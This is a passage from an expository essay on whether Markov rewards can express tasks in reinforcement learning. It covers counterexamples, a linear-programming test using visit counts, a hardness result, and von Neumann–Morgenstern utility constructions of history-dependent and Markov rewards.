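Abel and colleagues prove that, for each of the three kinds of task, there is an environment and a task of that kind that no Markov reward realises in that environment. The second counterexample proves all three cases.

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) informally restate the result with a stronger quantifier, claiming that for every finite environment there is a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward expresses. This is false for an environment with only one state, where a policy is just a choice of action. Alice can express any set of acceptable policies there by giving 1 point for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest.

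The stronger claim needs only a small correction, however. In any environment with at least two states and at least two actions available in each, Alice can accept just two policies that differ in exactly two states. Changing one action of either policy always gives an unacceptable one, so by the earlier argument both policies would have to be optimal from every state. Mixtures of the two would then be optimal as well, but Alice has ruled those out. This confirms the suggestion by Abel and colleagues that such examples "likely exist" for any environment with more than one state and more than one action.

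So the failure can occur in an ordinary environment, and wanting two jobs done once each seems like an ordinary task.

### One task in several environments

Alice may not know exactly which environment Bob will work in. Abel and colleagues show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

In one example, Bob moves from a start state to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. The acceptable policies take action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2. In the first of two environments, action 1 keeps Bob in place and action 2 moves him to the other state, so an acceptable policy takes him to state 1 and keeps him there. A reward of 1 in state 1 and −1 in state 2 realises the task. The second environment swaps the effects of the actions. The same policies now take Bob to state 2 and keep him there, so the rewards must be reversed,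 and no single assignment of rewards to states works in both environments.

The proof assumes that the reward depends only on the state. If the reward can also depend on the action, giving a point for action 1 in state 1 and for action 2 in state 2 works in both environments. Abel and colleagues suspect that there are similar cases that even these rewards can't express.

Some orderings of policies cannot be expressed by a single Markov reward across two environments. Suppose Alice ranks walking the dog at both times of day first, π₁₂ and π₂₁ equal second, and never walking it last. With a discount of 0.9 and alternating mornings and evenings, the tie requires the extra reward for walking over vacuuming to be 0.9 times as large in the morning as in the evening. In a second environment, morning comes once and evening then lasts for ever. The evening steps together have nine times the weight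 of the single morning, so the tie requires the extra reward to be nine times as large in the morning. A reward can meet either condition alone, but it can meet both only if the extra rewards are zero, and then all four policies tie.

For some tasks, Alice does not need to know precisely which environment Bob will be in, although Abel and colleagues conclude that she must. If only one policy is acceptable, she can give Bob a point for each action it prescribes, which works in any environment, apart from the problem of unvisited states. Alice needs to know the environment when her task involves trade-offs between rewards at different states, because the environment determines how often Bob collects each reward.

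### Fixing the states in advance

The obvious objection to the theorem is that it depends on how the states are chosen. "Morning" and "evening" are enough to predict which time of day comes next, but they leave out which job Bob has just done. If the evening state included one extra bit recording the morning's job, Alice could reward him for doing the other one. On this view, the counterexample results from a flawed description of the house rather than a limit on what reward can express.

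Abel and colleagues anticipate the objection in an appendix. They reply that they aimed to study Markov rewards in finite environments whose states and actions are already settled when Alice arrives, and that it is natural to ask what a Markov reward can do in a given environment. They grant that rewards based on history are worth considering, but ask whether the states must then change too to keep the Markov property. They also doubt that rewards based on the whole history are a reasonable target for learning, because there are so many histories.

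This answer justifies the question they chose, but it also limits what the theorem shows about Sutton's hypothesis. A defender of the hypothesis can accept every counterexample and ask for a better description of the environment. Still, the theorem goes further than the coffee robot example, because here the states rule out every reward that would convey the task, not just one particular reward.

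Only Alice needs the extra bit, to say that both policies are acceptable. Bob can follow either one using only the time of day. Abel, Dabney and colleagues have an algorithm that detects when a task has no Markov reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, they suggest treating this result as a sign that the chosen states may be insufficient for learning the task.

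## Testing whether a task has a Markov reward

Before she trains Bob, Alice should check whether any Markov reward can express her task. Abel and colleagues give an algorithm for this. It takes a task and an environment, including the discount, and returns either a Markov reward function that expresses the task or a symbol meaning that none exists.

### Visit counts

The algorithm starts by working out how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. In the house with two states, Bob is in the morning state on every odd-numbered step, so at a discount of 0.9 his mornings add up to

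1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) = 5.263.

His evenings come one step later and add up to 0.9 times as much, or 4.737. The four policies differ in the job that receives each count:

| Policy | Morning, walk | Morning, vacuum | Evening, walk | Evening, vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₁₁ | 5.263 | 0 | 4.737 | 0 |
| π₁₂ | 5.263 | 0 | 0 | 4.737 |
| π₂₁ | 0 | 5.263 | 4.737 | 0 |
| π₂₂ | 0 | 5.263 | 0 | 4.737 |

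In an environment that involves chance, these are expected counts, and the algorithm finds them by solving one linear equation per state.

A policy's value is the sum, over all states and actions, of the visit count times the reward. This is the dot product V = R · ρ, where R is the list of rewards and ρ is the list of visit counts.

A new action in one state can change how often Bob reaches all the others, so value is not a linear function of the policy. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) therefore uses visit counts instead of policies. Once Alice has the counts, "π₁₂ is better than π₁₁" becomes a linear inequality in four unknown rewards. Finding rewards that satisfy many such inequalities is a linear programming problem, which standard software can solve.

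Current work on inverse reinforcement learning also uses visit counts, which many papers call occupancy measures. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) scales them to sum to 1, which would turn Bob's 5.263 and 4.737 into 0.526 and 0.474. A policy is then optimal for a reward exactly when no other possible set of counts gives more reward.

### The fringe

Alice could compare every acceptable policy with every bad one, but ten states and four actions already give about a million policies. Abel and colleagues compare the acceptable policies only with the fringe, which consists of the bad policies that differ from some acceptable policy in exactly one state. With ten states and three alternative actions in each, a policy has only 30 such neighbours. (The paper's own bound on the size of the fringe omits a factor for the number of states, but the fringe is still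 small enough for the argument to work.)

To see why these comparisons are enough, suppose some reward puts every acceptable policy strictly above every fringe policy. If an acceptable policy is not optimal from every state, then by the policy-improvement theorem Bob can change its action in one state without lowering its value from the start state. He can repeat this until the policy is optimal from every state. He never reaches a bad policy on the way, because the first bad one would belong to the fringe and so be worse than the acceptable policy just before it. The acceptable policies therefore include an optimal one, π*.

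Bob can improve any bad policy in the same way until it is optimal from every state, and then replace its remaining actions one at a time with those of π*, which are equally good. The value from the start state never falls during these changes. Since the final policy is acceptable, some policy in the sequence must be in the fringe. So the bad policy is no better than that fringe policy, which is strictly worse than every acceptable policy.

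The algorithm also finds a suitable reward whenever one exists. The task itself requires the comparisons with the fringe, so any reward that expresses the task satisfies them.

Alice can use the same reasoning to check a task without a computer. If her task has a Markov reward, Bob can get from any acceptable policy to any other by changing one action at a time, without passing through a bad policy. "Each job once a day" fails this check because both policies between π₁₂ and π₂₁ are bad. But a task can pass and still have no suitable reward. "At least one walk a day" passes, since Bob can go from π₁₂ to π₁₁ to π₂₁, but no reward realises its equal version.

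### The margin

A linear program can require one value to be at least as high as another, but it can't directly require it to be strictly higher. A reward of 0 everywhere would satisfy every "at least as high" condition, because all policies would tie. Abel and colleagues therefore add a margin ε and ask for the largest ε such that

value of a fringe policy + ε ≤ value of an acceptable policy.

In the equal version, the program also requires all the acceptable policies to have the same value, so it compares only one of them with the fringe policies. In the range version, it compares each acceptable policy with each fringe policy. If the largest margin is positive, the algorithm outputs the rewards that achieve it. Otherwise, it reports that no suitable reward exists.

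The size of the margin is meaningful only if the rewards have limits. If a set of rewards gives a margin of 1, multiplying them all by 1,000 gives a margin of 1,000, so there is no largest margin. The published pseudocode sets no limits, but Alice can require every reward to lie between 0 and 1. She loses no tasks, because any reward function can be fitted into this range. Adding the same number to every reward shifts all values equally, and multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Abel and Ho point out that a reward of 7, for example, has meaning only through the preferences it helps produce.

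Suppose Alice accepts only π₁₂, a walk in the morning and vacuuming in the evening. The fringe consists of π₁₁ and π₂₂. Write a and b for the morning rewards for walking and vacuuming, and c and d for the evening ones. The two conditions simplify to

ε ≤ 4.737 (d − c) and ε ≤ 5.263 (a − b).

With rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible margin is 4.737. Alice can reach it by giving 1 point for each job that π₁₂ prescribes and 0 for the others (a = d = 1 and b = c = 0). Then π₁₂ has value 10, π₁₁ has 5.263 and π₂₂ has 4.737. The program left out π₂₁, but its value is 0, so it also falls below π₁₂.

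Now let her accept both π₁₂ and π₂₁. The fringe is the same, and the program requires

V₁₂ = V₂₁, V₁₁ + ε ≤ V₁₂ and V₂₂ + ε ≤ V₁₂.

Adding the two inequalities gives V₁₁ + V₂₂ + 2ε ≤ 2V₁₂. Because the acceptable policies tie, 2V₁₂ equals V₁₂ + V₂₁, which equals V₁₁ + V₂₂ under any Markov reward. So 2ε ≤ 0, and the largest margin is zero, as in the range version.

For "at least one walk a day", the fringe contains only π₂₂. In the range version, Alice gets a margin of 4.737 by giving 1 point per walk. In the equal version, π₂₂ has to tie with the other three policies, so the margin is zero.

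Miura describes the range version geometrically, treating each policy's visit counts as the coordinates of a point. A reward and a cut-off score define a flat boundary through this space. Such a boundary can separate the good points from the bad ones exactly when no weighted average of good points coincides with a weighted average of bad ones. For "each job once a day", the point halfway between π₁₂ and π₂₁ has the counts 2.632, 2.632, 2.368 and 2.368, and so does the point halfway between π₁₁ and π₂₂. No Markov reward can therefore separate the acceptable policies from the bad ones. If Bob tossed a coin at the start to choose between the two acceptable policies, he would do each job in each state as often, on average, as if he had tossed it to choose between the two bad ones.

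The same method works for the other kinds of task. For an ordering of policies, Alice needs one inequality or equation for each comparison. For an ordering of trajectories, she uses the discounted counts along each trajectory instead of expected visit counts. If Bob might work in any of several environments with the same states and actions, she can put the conditions from all of them into a single program, which will find one reward that works in every environment if one exists.

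### How the work grows

Abel and colleagues prove that all three versions of the test run in polynomial time if rewards can take infinitely many values, meaning that the number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the input size. For an ordering of policies, they measure the input by the number of comparisons, N, and estimate that the linear program takes about N³ steps.

But N itself can be enormous. A complete ranking of the policies for ten states and four actions has about a million entries, and a million cubed is 10¹⁸. Sets of acceptable policies can be just as long. In an environment with 20 states and two actions, "use the first action in at least one state" accepts 1,048,575 of the 1,048,576 policies, and Alice would have to list every one of them. Thirty choices among four actions give another 10¹⁸ or so possible sequences, so a complete ordering of trajectories can be longer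 still. The test is fast relative to the length of the list, which can be exponentially longer than the sentence Alice started with. (Bowling and colleagues avoid such lists by constructing a reward from preferences over histories.)

The problem becomes much harder if Alice may use only a few reward values. Abel and colleagues study the case in which Bob earns either 0 or 1 for entering each state, and Alice specifies some comparisons between policies. They prove that deciding whether a suitable reward exists is NP-hard. A polynomial-time method for it would therefore give polynomial-time methods for a large family of problems that have no known ones.

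The proof turns a logical puzzle into a reward-design problem. The puzzle is to decide whether each variable can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list, such as "x or y or z is true", is satisfied. In the matching environment, Bob makes a single choice, and each action takes him to one of several final states with known probabilities. One action always leads to one final state, a second action always leads to another, and Alice ranks the second action above the first. Because rewards can only be 0 or 1, the first action's final state must earn 0 and the second's must earn 1.

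Each variable x gets two more final states, "x" and "not x", and an action that leads to each of them half of the time. Alice ranks this action strictly between the first two, so it must be worth ½, and exactly one of "x" and "not x" must earn the point. Each clause gets an action that leads to its three final states with equal probability. Alice ranks it above the action worth 0, so at least one of the three must earn a point. Any reward that fits all her comparisons is therefore a solution to the puzzle. (The published proof uses a different comparison for clauses made of negated variables, which has the wrong effect, but treating all clauses in the way described here repairs it.)

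If Alice could also award half a point, she could give it to every "x" and every "not x". All her comparisons would then hold whether or not the puzzle had a solution, so she could find a reward without solving it. The hardness result matters to a designer who wants simple scores, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure, because she may find it much harder to assign them than a designer who can use any number.

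### Random tasks in small environments

The theorem proves that inexpressible tasks exist, but not how common they are. To estimate that, Abel and colleagues ran the test on random sets of acceptable policies. Each value on their graphs comes from 200 random tasks, enough to estimate a percentage to within about 7 percentage points. The environments had four states, three actions, a discount of 0.95 and randomly chosen transitions, and each task had two acceptable policies, except where they varied one of these settings.

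They found that the share of expressible tasks was below 100 per cent in nearly every setting. It was higher for the range version than for the equal version, and it fell as the number of acceptable policies grew. The trend they found most striking was that the share also fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. To vary this difference, they took a random policy and made others from it by tossing a weighted coin in each state and replacing the action with a randomly chosen one if the coin came up heads. Raising the probability of heads made the policies differ more.

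The earlier check by hand shows why. A Markov reward can express a task with exactly two acceptable policies only if they differ in just one state, since otherwise a policy that combines their actions would be bad. If the coin comes up heads 10 per cent of the time, a second policy made in this way differs from the first in at most one of the four states about 98 per cent of the time. If the coin always comes up heads, this falls to about 11 per cent. These percentages are upper limits on the share of two-policy tasks that a Markov reward can express, because it may also fail to express tasks whose policies differ only in unvisited states.

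Abel and colleagues conclude that inexpressible tasks are not confined to specially constructed ones. This holds for random lists of acceptable policies, and counting all possible lists gives even stronger support. Four states and three actions give 81 policies, and so about 2.4 × 10²⁴ possible lists. The visit counts of these policies are points in a space of at most eight dimensions, and flat boundaries can divide 81 such points in at most about 65 billion ways. So even in the range version, a Markov reward can express fewer than one list in ten trillion.

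That fraction is a poor guide to how often a designer's task will lack a Markov reward, because almost all of these sets are arbitrary collections of policies that nobody would ask for. People's tasks usually follow a rule, such as reaching a place or avoiding a hazard. The experiments did not sample such tasks. They also covered only environments with a few states, and Abel and colleagues warn that the trends probably depend on the environments they chose.

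The effect of spread may still be a useful warning. Tasks like "go all the way round, in either direction" accept very different policies and reject the mixtures between them, so they fail for the same reason as most random pairs. But "use the first action in at least one state" also accepts policies that differ in every state, and in the range version a simple reward of 1 point for each use of that action works. So Alice should worry less about how far apart her acceptable policies are than about whether she would also accept the policies in between.

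### Learning from a designed reward

Abel and colleagues also tested how well Bob learns from a reward produced by the linear program. They used Russell and Norvig's four-by-three grid, which contains the goal, the fire and a wall. Bob moves in his chosen direction with probability 0.65 and otherwise slips to one side. The task had two acceptable policies, both very cautious. Under these policies, when Bob is next to the fire, he heads at right angles to the direction he needs to go, so he can't enter the fire and moves forward only by slipping.

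Bob used Q-learning, which estimates the return from taking each action in each state and acting as well as possible afterwards. He trained for 250 episodes of ten steps each, and Abel and colleagues repeated the experiment 50 times. After every episode, they measured how closely the policy Bob estimated to be best matched the nearer of the two acceptable ones. With the designed reward, he quickly learned an acceptable policy. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, the average match at the end of training was still slightly lower than with the designed reward.

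This gap does not show that the usual reward is worse, as Abel and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix. They scored Bob by his agreement with the same two policies they had used to compute the designed reward, while the usual reward encourages somewhat different behaviour. The experiment shows that, in one small grid, a reward from the linear program was easy to learn from. But Alice had to write down two complete policies to get that reward, so she already knew how to do what Bob then learned.

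## Goals as preferences over histories

To get a reward from the linear program, Alice had to specify how Bob should act. Bowling and colleagues instead define goals by what Alice wants to happen, leaving Bob to work out how to act. Alice ranks histories, for example, preferring a day with one walk and one round of vacuuming to a day with two walks. She can do this before she knows which house Bob will work in.

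### Ranking what happens

Because chance can affect what happens, Alice's ranking has to cover lotteries as well as single histories. A lottery is a probability distribution over finitely many histories. If A and B are lotteries, pA + (1 − p)B is the lottery that gives A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. Alice's goal is the relation ≿, where A ≿ B means she likes A at least as much as B. A ~ B means she is indifferent between them.

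A policy π and an environment together determine a probability distribution Dₙ(π) over histories of n steps. Under Alice's goal, π₁ is at least as good as π₂ if Dₙ(π₁) ≿ Dₙ(π₂) for all sufficiently large n. This rule also covers tasks with no end.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also rank lotteries, but over the trajectories of a given environment. This difference is smaller than it looks, because they use the environment only to determine which trajectories are possible. Its probabilities do not affect the ranking.

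Psychologists separate goals from circumstances in a similar way when they test whether an animal is acting out of habit. Abel and Ho describe experiments in which a rat learns where to find water in a maze and the experimenters then move the water. If the rat soon stops running to the old place, the experimenters take this as evidence that it had a goal. A rat that was only following the policy "turn left at the second corner" would keep turning left.

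Abel and Ho also point out that behaviours combine badly. Suppose a rat has a good route for collecting a big cheese and a small blue one, and another for collecting the same big cheese and a small pink one. If it averages the two routes, it may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. It can collect all three by combining the goals first and then planning a new route.

Alice may find it easier to say what she wants next, given what Bob has already done. After a walk she wants vacuuming, and after vacuuming she wants a walk. But in the morning, Bob can't tell from these two preferences which she wants first. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out that, in general, preferences conditional on a history do not easily allow comparisons across different histories. The paper therefore starts with a ranking of all histories and derives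 the conditional preferences from it.

### The unreachable state again

In the first counterexample by Abel and colleagues, Alice accepted π₂₁ and rejected π₂₂, although the two policies differ only in a state that Bob never reaches. Both policies produce the history "left, action 2, left, action 2" and so on with certainty, so Dₙ(π₂₁) = Dₙ(π₂₂) for every n. Since Alice cannot prefer a distribution to itself, she must rank the two policies equally.

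Bowling and colleagues assume that a policy's rank depends on the ranking of the histories it produces, which rules out the counterexample. Abel and colleagues had themselves noted that an axiom Pitis proposed in 2019 excludes such preferences.

The new definition from Bowling and colleagues keeps most of what people want in such cases, so it doesn't simply define the problem away. The night guard's employer can still rank a night when the guard responds to a fire by calling the fire brigade above one when the guard runs away. She loses only the ability to rank a guard who would call above a guard who would run in a building that never has a fire.

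The task of doing each job once does not go away so easily, because its good and bad policies produce different histories.

### Four conditions on the ranking

Numbers can represent Alice's ranking only if it is orderly. The standard conditions for this come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory in the 1940s. The conditions apply to all lotteries A, B and C.

| Condition | In symbols | In words |
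|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A ≿ B or B ≿ A (or both) | Alice can compare any two lotteries |
| Transitivity | If A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C | Her preferences do not run in a circle |
| Independence | A ≿ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C, for every p with 0 < p < 1 | Mixing the same third lottery into both options does not change which she prefers |
| Continuity | If A ≿ B ≿ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ~ B for some p from 0 to 1 | Some gamble between the better and the worse option is exactly as good as the one in between |

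Completeness requires Alice to be able to compare any two options, though she may be indifferent between them. Bowling and colleagues contrast being equally happy with an apple or a banana, which is indifference, with being unable to compare justice and mercy at all, which violates completeness.

Independence is less obvious, and Bowling and colleagues note that it made people sceptical of von Neumann and Morgenstern's results. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend it with an example in which a coin determines whether Alice gets C or her own choice between A and B. The coin has already landed, but she has not seen the result. Her choice matters only if the coin did not land on C, and in that case she gets what she chose, so she should choose whichever of A and B she prefers. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes independence as a cancellation law. Alice can cancel the part that two lotteries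 share, as one cancels equal terms on both sides of an inequality.

(The probability p must be strictly between 0 and 1. At p = 0, both mixtures are just C, so they tie whatever Alice thinks of A and B. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh include the endpoints in their version, which is presumably a slip.)

Some reasonable-looking goals break one of these conditions. For a goal that meets all four, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem guarantees a utility function u, which gives each history a number such that

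A ≿ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B),

where the utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its histories, weighted by their probabilities. The converse holds too, so any ranking by expected utility meets the four conditions. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit. Like a temperature in Celsius, it can be rescaled to au + b, with a positive, without changing any comparison.

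### Building the numbers

A ranking of histories alone does not determine u. As Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out, someone who prefers x to y and y to z may or may not prefer y to an even chance of x or z. That depends on how much better x is than y, which gambles can measure.

Take a single day in Bob's house. Alice's favourite history is one with each job done once, in either order, and the worst is the empty history, in which nothing has happened yet. Give these the utilities 1 and 0. For any history in between, Alice considers a gamble that gives the best history with probability p and the empty one otherwise. The utility is the value of p at which she is indifferent between the gamble and the history itself. Suppose her answers are as follows:

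| History | Break-even chance of the best history | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 0 |
| One job done, either one | 20% | 0.2 |
| Vacuumed twice | 20% | 0.2 |
| Walked twice | 30% | 0.3 |
| One walk and one round of vacuuming | 100% | 1 |

Alice can find each of these figures through a series of comparisons. She starts with an even gamble and says whether it is better or worse than the history in question. The next gamble is set at the midpoint of the remaining range, so each answer halves that range. Ten answers narrow the figure to about a tenth of a percentage point.

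Suppose Bob walks the dog in the morning and tosses a coin in the evening to choose between the two jobs. The result is equally likely to be the best history or two walks. By independence, Alice can replace the two walks with the gamble she considers equally good, which is a 30 per cent chance of the best history. The whole lottery is then as good as a 50 + 15 = 65 per cent chance of the best history, and its utility is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.65. She can reduce every lottery over these histories to a chance of the best one in the same way. A higher chance is better, so she can compare lotteries by comparing their expected utilities, which is the main idea of the theorem's proof.

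Over longer periods there may be no best history, because adding another good day always makes a history better. The same method still works if we fix the utilities of two histories, such as 0 for nothing and 1 for one good day. If Alice is then indifferent between one good day for certain and an even chance of two good days or nothing, two good days have a utility of 2.

### A reward that reads the whole history

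Bowling and colleagues turn the utility function into a reward by paying Bob for each change in utility. Write h·t for the history h followed by the transition t, which consists of one observation and one action. The reward for t after h is

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

Suppose Bob walks the dog in the morning. Utility rises from 0 to 0.2, so he receives a reward of 0.2. If he vacuums in the evening, utility rises from 0.2 to 1.0, and he receives 0.8. His total reward is 1.0, which is the utility of the completed day. If he walks the dog again instead, he receives only 0.1 in the evening, for a total of 0.3.

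The same cancellation happens over any number of steps. If hₖ is the history after k steps and the empty history has a utility of 0, the rewards add up to

[u(h₁) − 0] + [u(h₂) − u(h₁)] + … + [u(hₙ) − u(hₙ₋₁)] = u(hₙ).

Each intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes to the last term. A policy's expected total reward after n steps is therefore the utility of Dₙ(π). By the theorem, comparing these totals is the same as comparing the distributions by Alice's goal, so her goal and the reward rank all policies the same way in every environment.

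This is the first positive result about the reward hypothesis. The four conditions are sufficient if the reward may depend on the whole history. The result covers the task of doing each job once, since an evening walk can now earn 0.8 if Bob vacuumed in the morning and 0.1 if he walked the dog. A Markov reward cannot express this task because it depends only on the time of day and the action.

The formula adds up the rewards with a discount of 1 at every step. A fixed discount below 1 would also work in principle, because Alice could increase later rewards to cancel it. With a discount of 0.9, she would set the reward for vacuuming to 0.8 / 0.9 ≈ 0.89. By the fifty-first step, she would have to multiply each reward by about 194.

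For a task that lasts one day, the utility of a half-finished day affects only when Bob gets his points. If Alice valued one completed job at 0.5 instead of 0.2, he would earn 0.5 and then 0.5 for a good day, instead of 0.2 and then 0.8. The totals would stay the same, and so would the ranking of policies based on them.

The drawback is that this can require a lot of memory. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh observe that, under the four conditions alone, every trajectory is a separate item with its own utility. Some goals follow a short rule that makes most of this detail unnecessary, but the conditions do not guarantee one. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that an agent or observer with limited resources may be unable to compute the reward.

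### The charge of triviality

Bowling and colleagues say that the hypothesis holds "trivially" under the four conditions. The construction splits a utility function into rewards and then sums them. A critic might go further and argue that the hypothesis is empty, because any behaviour maximises some reward.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh agree that the hypothesis is true if the goal is only to follow a deterministic policy that depends on the current state alone, since the designer can give +1 for each action the policy prescribes and −1 for any other. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) extends this to stochastic policies by proving that every policy is optimal under some reward in every environment. For example, a reward can penalise only the actions that the policy never takes, but then other policies that avoid those actions are also optimal.

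The same trick works with utilities. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, any history of behaviour is consistent with maximising expected utility, because the agent's utility function could rate that history above all others. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature twitching on the ground, which could be pursuing its goal perfectly if its utility function assigns 1 to whatever it in fact does.

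Bowling and colleagues do not want to defend the hypothesis by treating goals as policies, because a goal that is already a policy leaves an agent almost nothing to compute. In chess, for example, a designer who wanted to give a program a point for every correct move would have to know the correct move in every position, so she would already have solved the game. She could instead write down, in one line, a preference for winning over drawing and for drawing over losing, which would leave the program almost all the work of finding good moves.

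Defining goals as preferences over histories rather than policies does not by itself rule out empty goals. Histories contain actions, so "the more often Bob obeys π, the better" is a preference over histories, and it meets all four conditions. If the definition excluded this preference, it would also exclude sensible rules of conduct, such as knocking before entering.

The four conditions also do not rule out any observed behaviour. Suppose a trader pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a cherry, and a third to get the apple back. If he is ranking fruit, his preferences are circular and violate transitivity. If he is ranking histories, the same trades can be consistent with transitivity, because he may enjoy trading enough to pay three pennies for it.

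So the charge succeeds against anyone who infers that an agent had a goal from finding a reward that fits its behaviour. It is weaker against a designer who starts with a goal and then looks for a reward, because her reward must do much more than make a suitable policy optimal. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh stress that a preference relation also specifies how good every other behaviour is.

Suppose Alice likes π₁₂ best (walk, then vacuum), likes π₂₁ almost as much, and dislikes doing the same job twice. The reward of +1 and −1 for following π₁₂, with a discount of 0.9, gives these values:

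| Policy | Morning | Evening | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₁₂ | walk | vacuum | 10 |
| π₁₁ | walk | walk | 0.53 |
| π₂₂ | vacuum | vacuum | −0.53 |
| π₂₁ | vacuum | walk | −10 |

The reward puts her favourite policy first and her second choice last. No other Markov reward can match her preferences either. Under any Markov reward in this house, the values of π₁₁ and π₂₂ have the same sum as those of π₁₂ and π₂₁, so if there are no ties, the policy opposite the best one must be the worst. Markov rewards can therefore produce only 8 of the 24 ways to rank the four policies without ties. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* reports a similar result for another small environment, where rewards can represent 6 of the 12 strict rankings that remain after half of the 24 are excluded by symmetry. But if the reward may depend on the history, Alice can choose the utilities of the four possible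 days freely, which makes all 24 rankings possible in a task that lasts one day.

The claim that every goal has a reward is therefore nearly trivial if the goal is a single policy or if the reward can depend on the whole history. It is substantive when the goal is a full ranking and the reward can depend only on the latest step, and Bowling and colleagues add their fifth condition, temporal indifference, for that case.

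### The agent's goals and the designer's

So far the goal has been a ranking of Bob's own histories, which Bowling and colleagues call a subjective goal. But Alice may care about things that Bob cannot observe. For example, she might want the dog to be calm in the evening, but Bob observes only the time of day.

For such objective goals, the designer, Alice, may observe more than the agent, Bob, and her observations may include his actions. Her goal is a preference relation over lotteries on *her* histories. The four conditions and the theorem apply as before, with Alice's observations in place of Bob's, and she sends him the resulting rewards.

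To Bob, the reward may then look random. Suppose Alice gives him 1 point if the dog is calm, which happens on nine evenings out of ten after a walk and three out of ten otherwise. The same action earns him a point on some evenings and nothing on others. He can learn by averaging over many evenings that a walk is worth 0.9 points and no walk 0.3, without needing to know why the reward varies.

Alice, the designer, could send Bob, the agent, each reward and its discount separately, but Bowling and colleagues let her send rewards that she has already discounted, so that Bob only has to add them up. If three steps are each worth 1 point to Alice, and the first two have discounts of 0.8 and 0.5, Bob receives 1, 0.8 and 0.4. To calculate the 0.4, Alice has to remember the product of the earlier discounts. So even if her underlying reward depends only on her latest observation, the number she sends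 also depends on the past.

An agent with no designer to send it rewards can also serve a goal beyond its own experience. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) distinguishes a bacterium's instrumental goals, such as moving in response to chemicals and keeping its acidity stable, from a terminal goal that operates across generations. The instrumental goals operate within the bacterium's lifetime, so its history could in principle contain the evidence for a reward, but it does not live to observe what happens generations later.

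When the goal is defined by what Alice observes, two policies that give her the same observations must tie, for the same reason that the two night guards did. If Bob sweeps the dirt under a rug that she never lifts, her ranking cannot place this below actually cleaning the floor, even though she wants the floor to be clean, not just to look clean. She can express that preference only if her observations include the floor under the rug or what Bob did with the broom.

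## The condition that makes the reward Markov

With the four axioms alone, Alice's reward for vacuuming in the evening may depend on what Bob did in the morning. To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, Temporal γ-Indifference, which limits how the start of a history can affect how Alice values the rest. They use this condition to prove which preferences a Markov reward represents.

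### Comparing differences

The notation t·h denotes the history that begins with the transition t and continues with the history h. If A is a lottery over histories, t·A is the lottery that puts t before each history in A. For example, let t be a step in which Bob stands idle, A a walk and B the empty history. Alice prefers A to B, and she also prefers t·A, an idle step followed by a walk, to t·B, an idle step alone. But her preference may be weaker after the idle step, because the walk comes later.

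Temporal indifference requires the difference between t·A and t·B to be γ(t) times the difference between A and B. The factor γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that depends on t but not on A or B. In utilities, this means

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)].

A condition on preferences should not mention utilities, so Bowling and colleagues turn the equation into a comparison of lotteries. Moving the subtracted terms to the other side gives

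u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A).

Dividing by 1 + γ(t) turns the coefficients into probabilities that add up to 1. Each side is then the expected utility of a lottery, and equal expected utilities mean indifference. Write p for the probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), so that the other probability is 1 − p. The condition is then that for all lotteries A and B and every transition t,

p(t·A) + (1 − p)B ~ p(t·B) + (1 − p)A.

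If γ(t) is 0.9 for the idle step, the two probabilities are about 0.526 and 0.474. Alice must be indifferent between a 52.6 per cent chance of a delayed walk, and otherwise nothing, and a 47.4 per cent chance of an immediate walk, and otherwise an idle step. If a walk is worth 1 and an idle step 0, the first lottery is worth 0.526 × 0.9 and the second 0.474 × 1, both about 0.474.

The condition is easier to put into words when γ(t) = 1. Suppose two futures are equally likely, and Alice has to put t in front of one of them. She must not mind which one t delays, even if one future is far better than the other.

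### The theorem and its proof

The Markov Reward Theorem concerns preference relations over lotteries of histories. Such a relation satisfies the four axioms and temporal indifference if and only if there are a utility function u, a reward r(t) for each transition and a discount γ(t) from 0 to 1 for each transition such that expected utility represents the preferences, the empty history ε has utility 0, and

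u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every transition t and history h.

Suppose that the preferences satisfy all five conditions. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem they have a utility function, and Alice can choose its zero point so that u(ε) = 0. Let r(t) be the utility u(t) of the history that consists of t alone. Now apply temporal indifference with A = h and B = ε. Since t·ε is just t, multiplying through by 1 + γ(t) gives

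u(t·h) + γ(t)u(ε) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h).

The term with u(ε) is zero and u(t) is r(t), which leaves the equation in the theorem.

For the converse, suppose that the equation holds. The four axioms hold because expected utility represents the preferences. For any two histories h₁ and h₂,

u(t·h₁) − γ(t)u(h₁) = r(t) = u(t·h₂) − γ(t)u(h₂).

Moving the subtracted terms across the equation and dividing by 1 + γ(t) shows that the two lotteries in the definition of temporal indifference have equal expected utility. Averaging over histories extends the result from single histories to lotteries, which completes the proof.

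Applying the equation repeatedly to a history of three transitions gives

u(t₁·t₂·t₃) = r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃).

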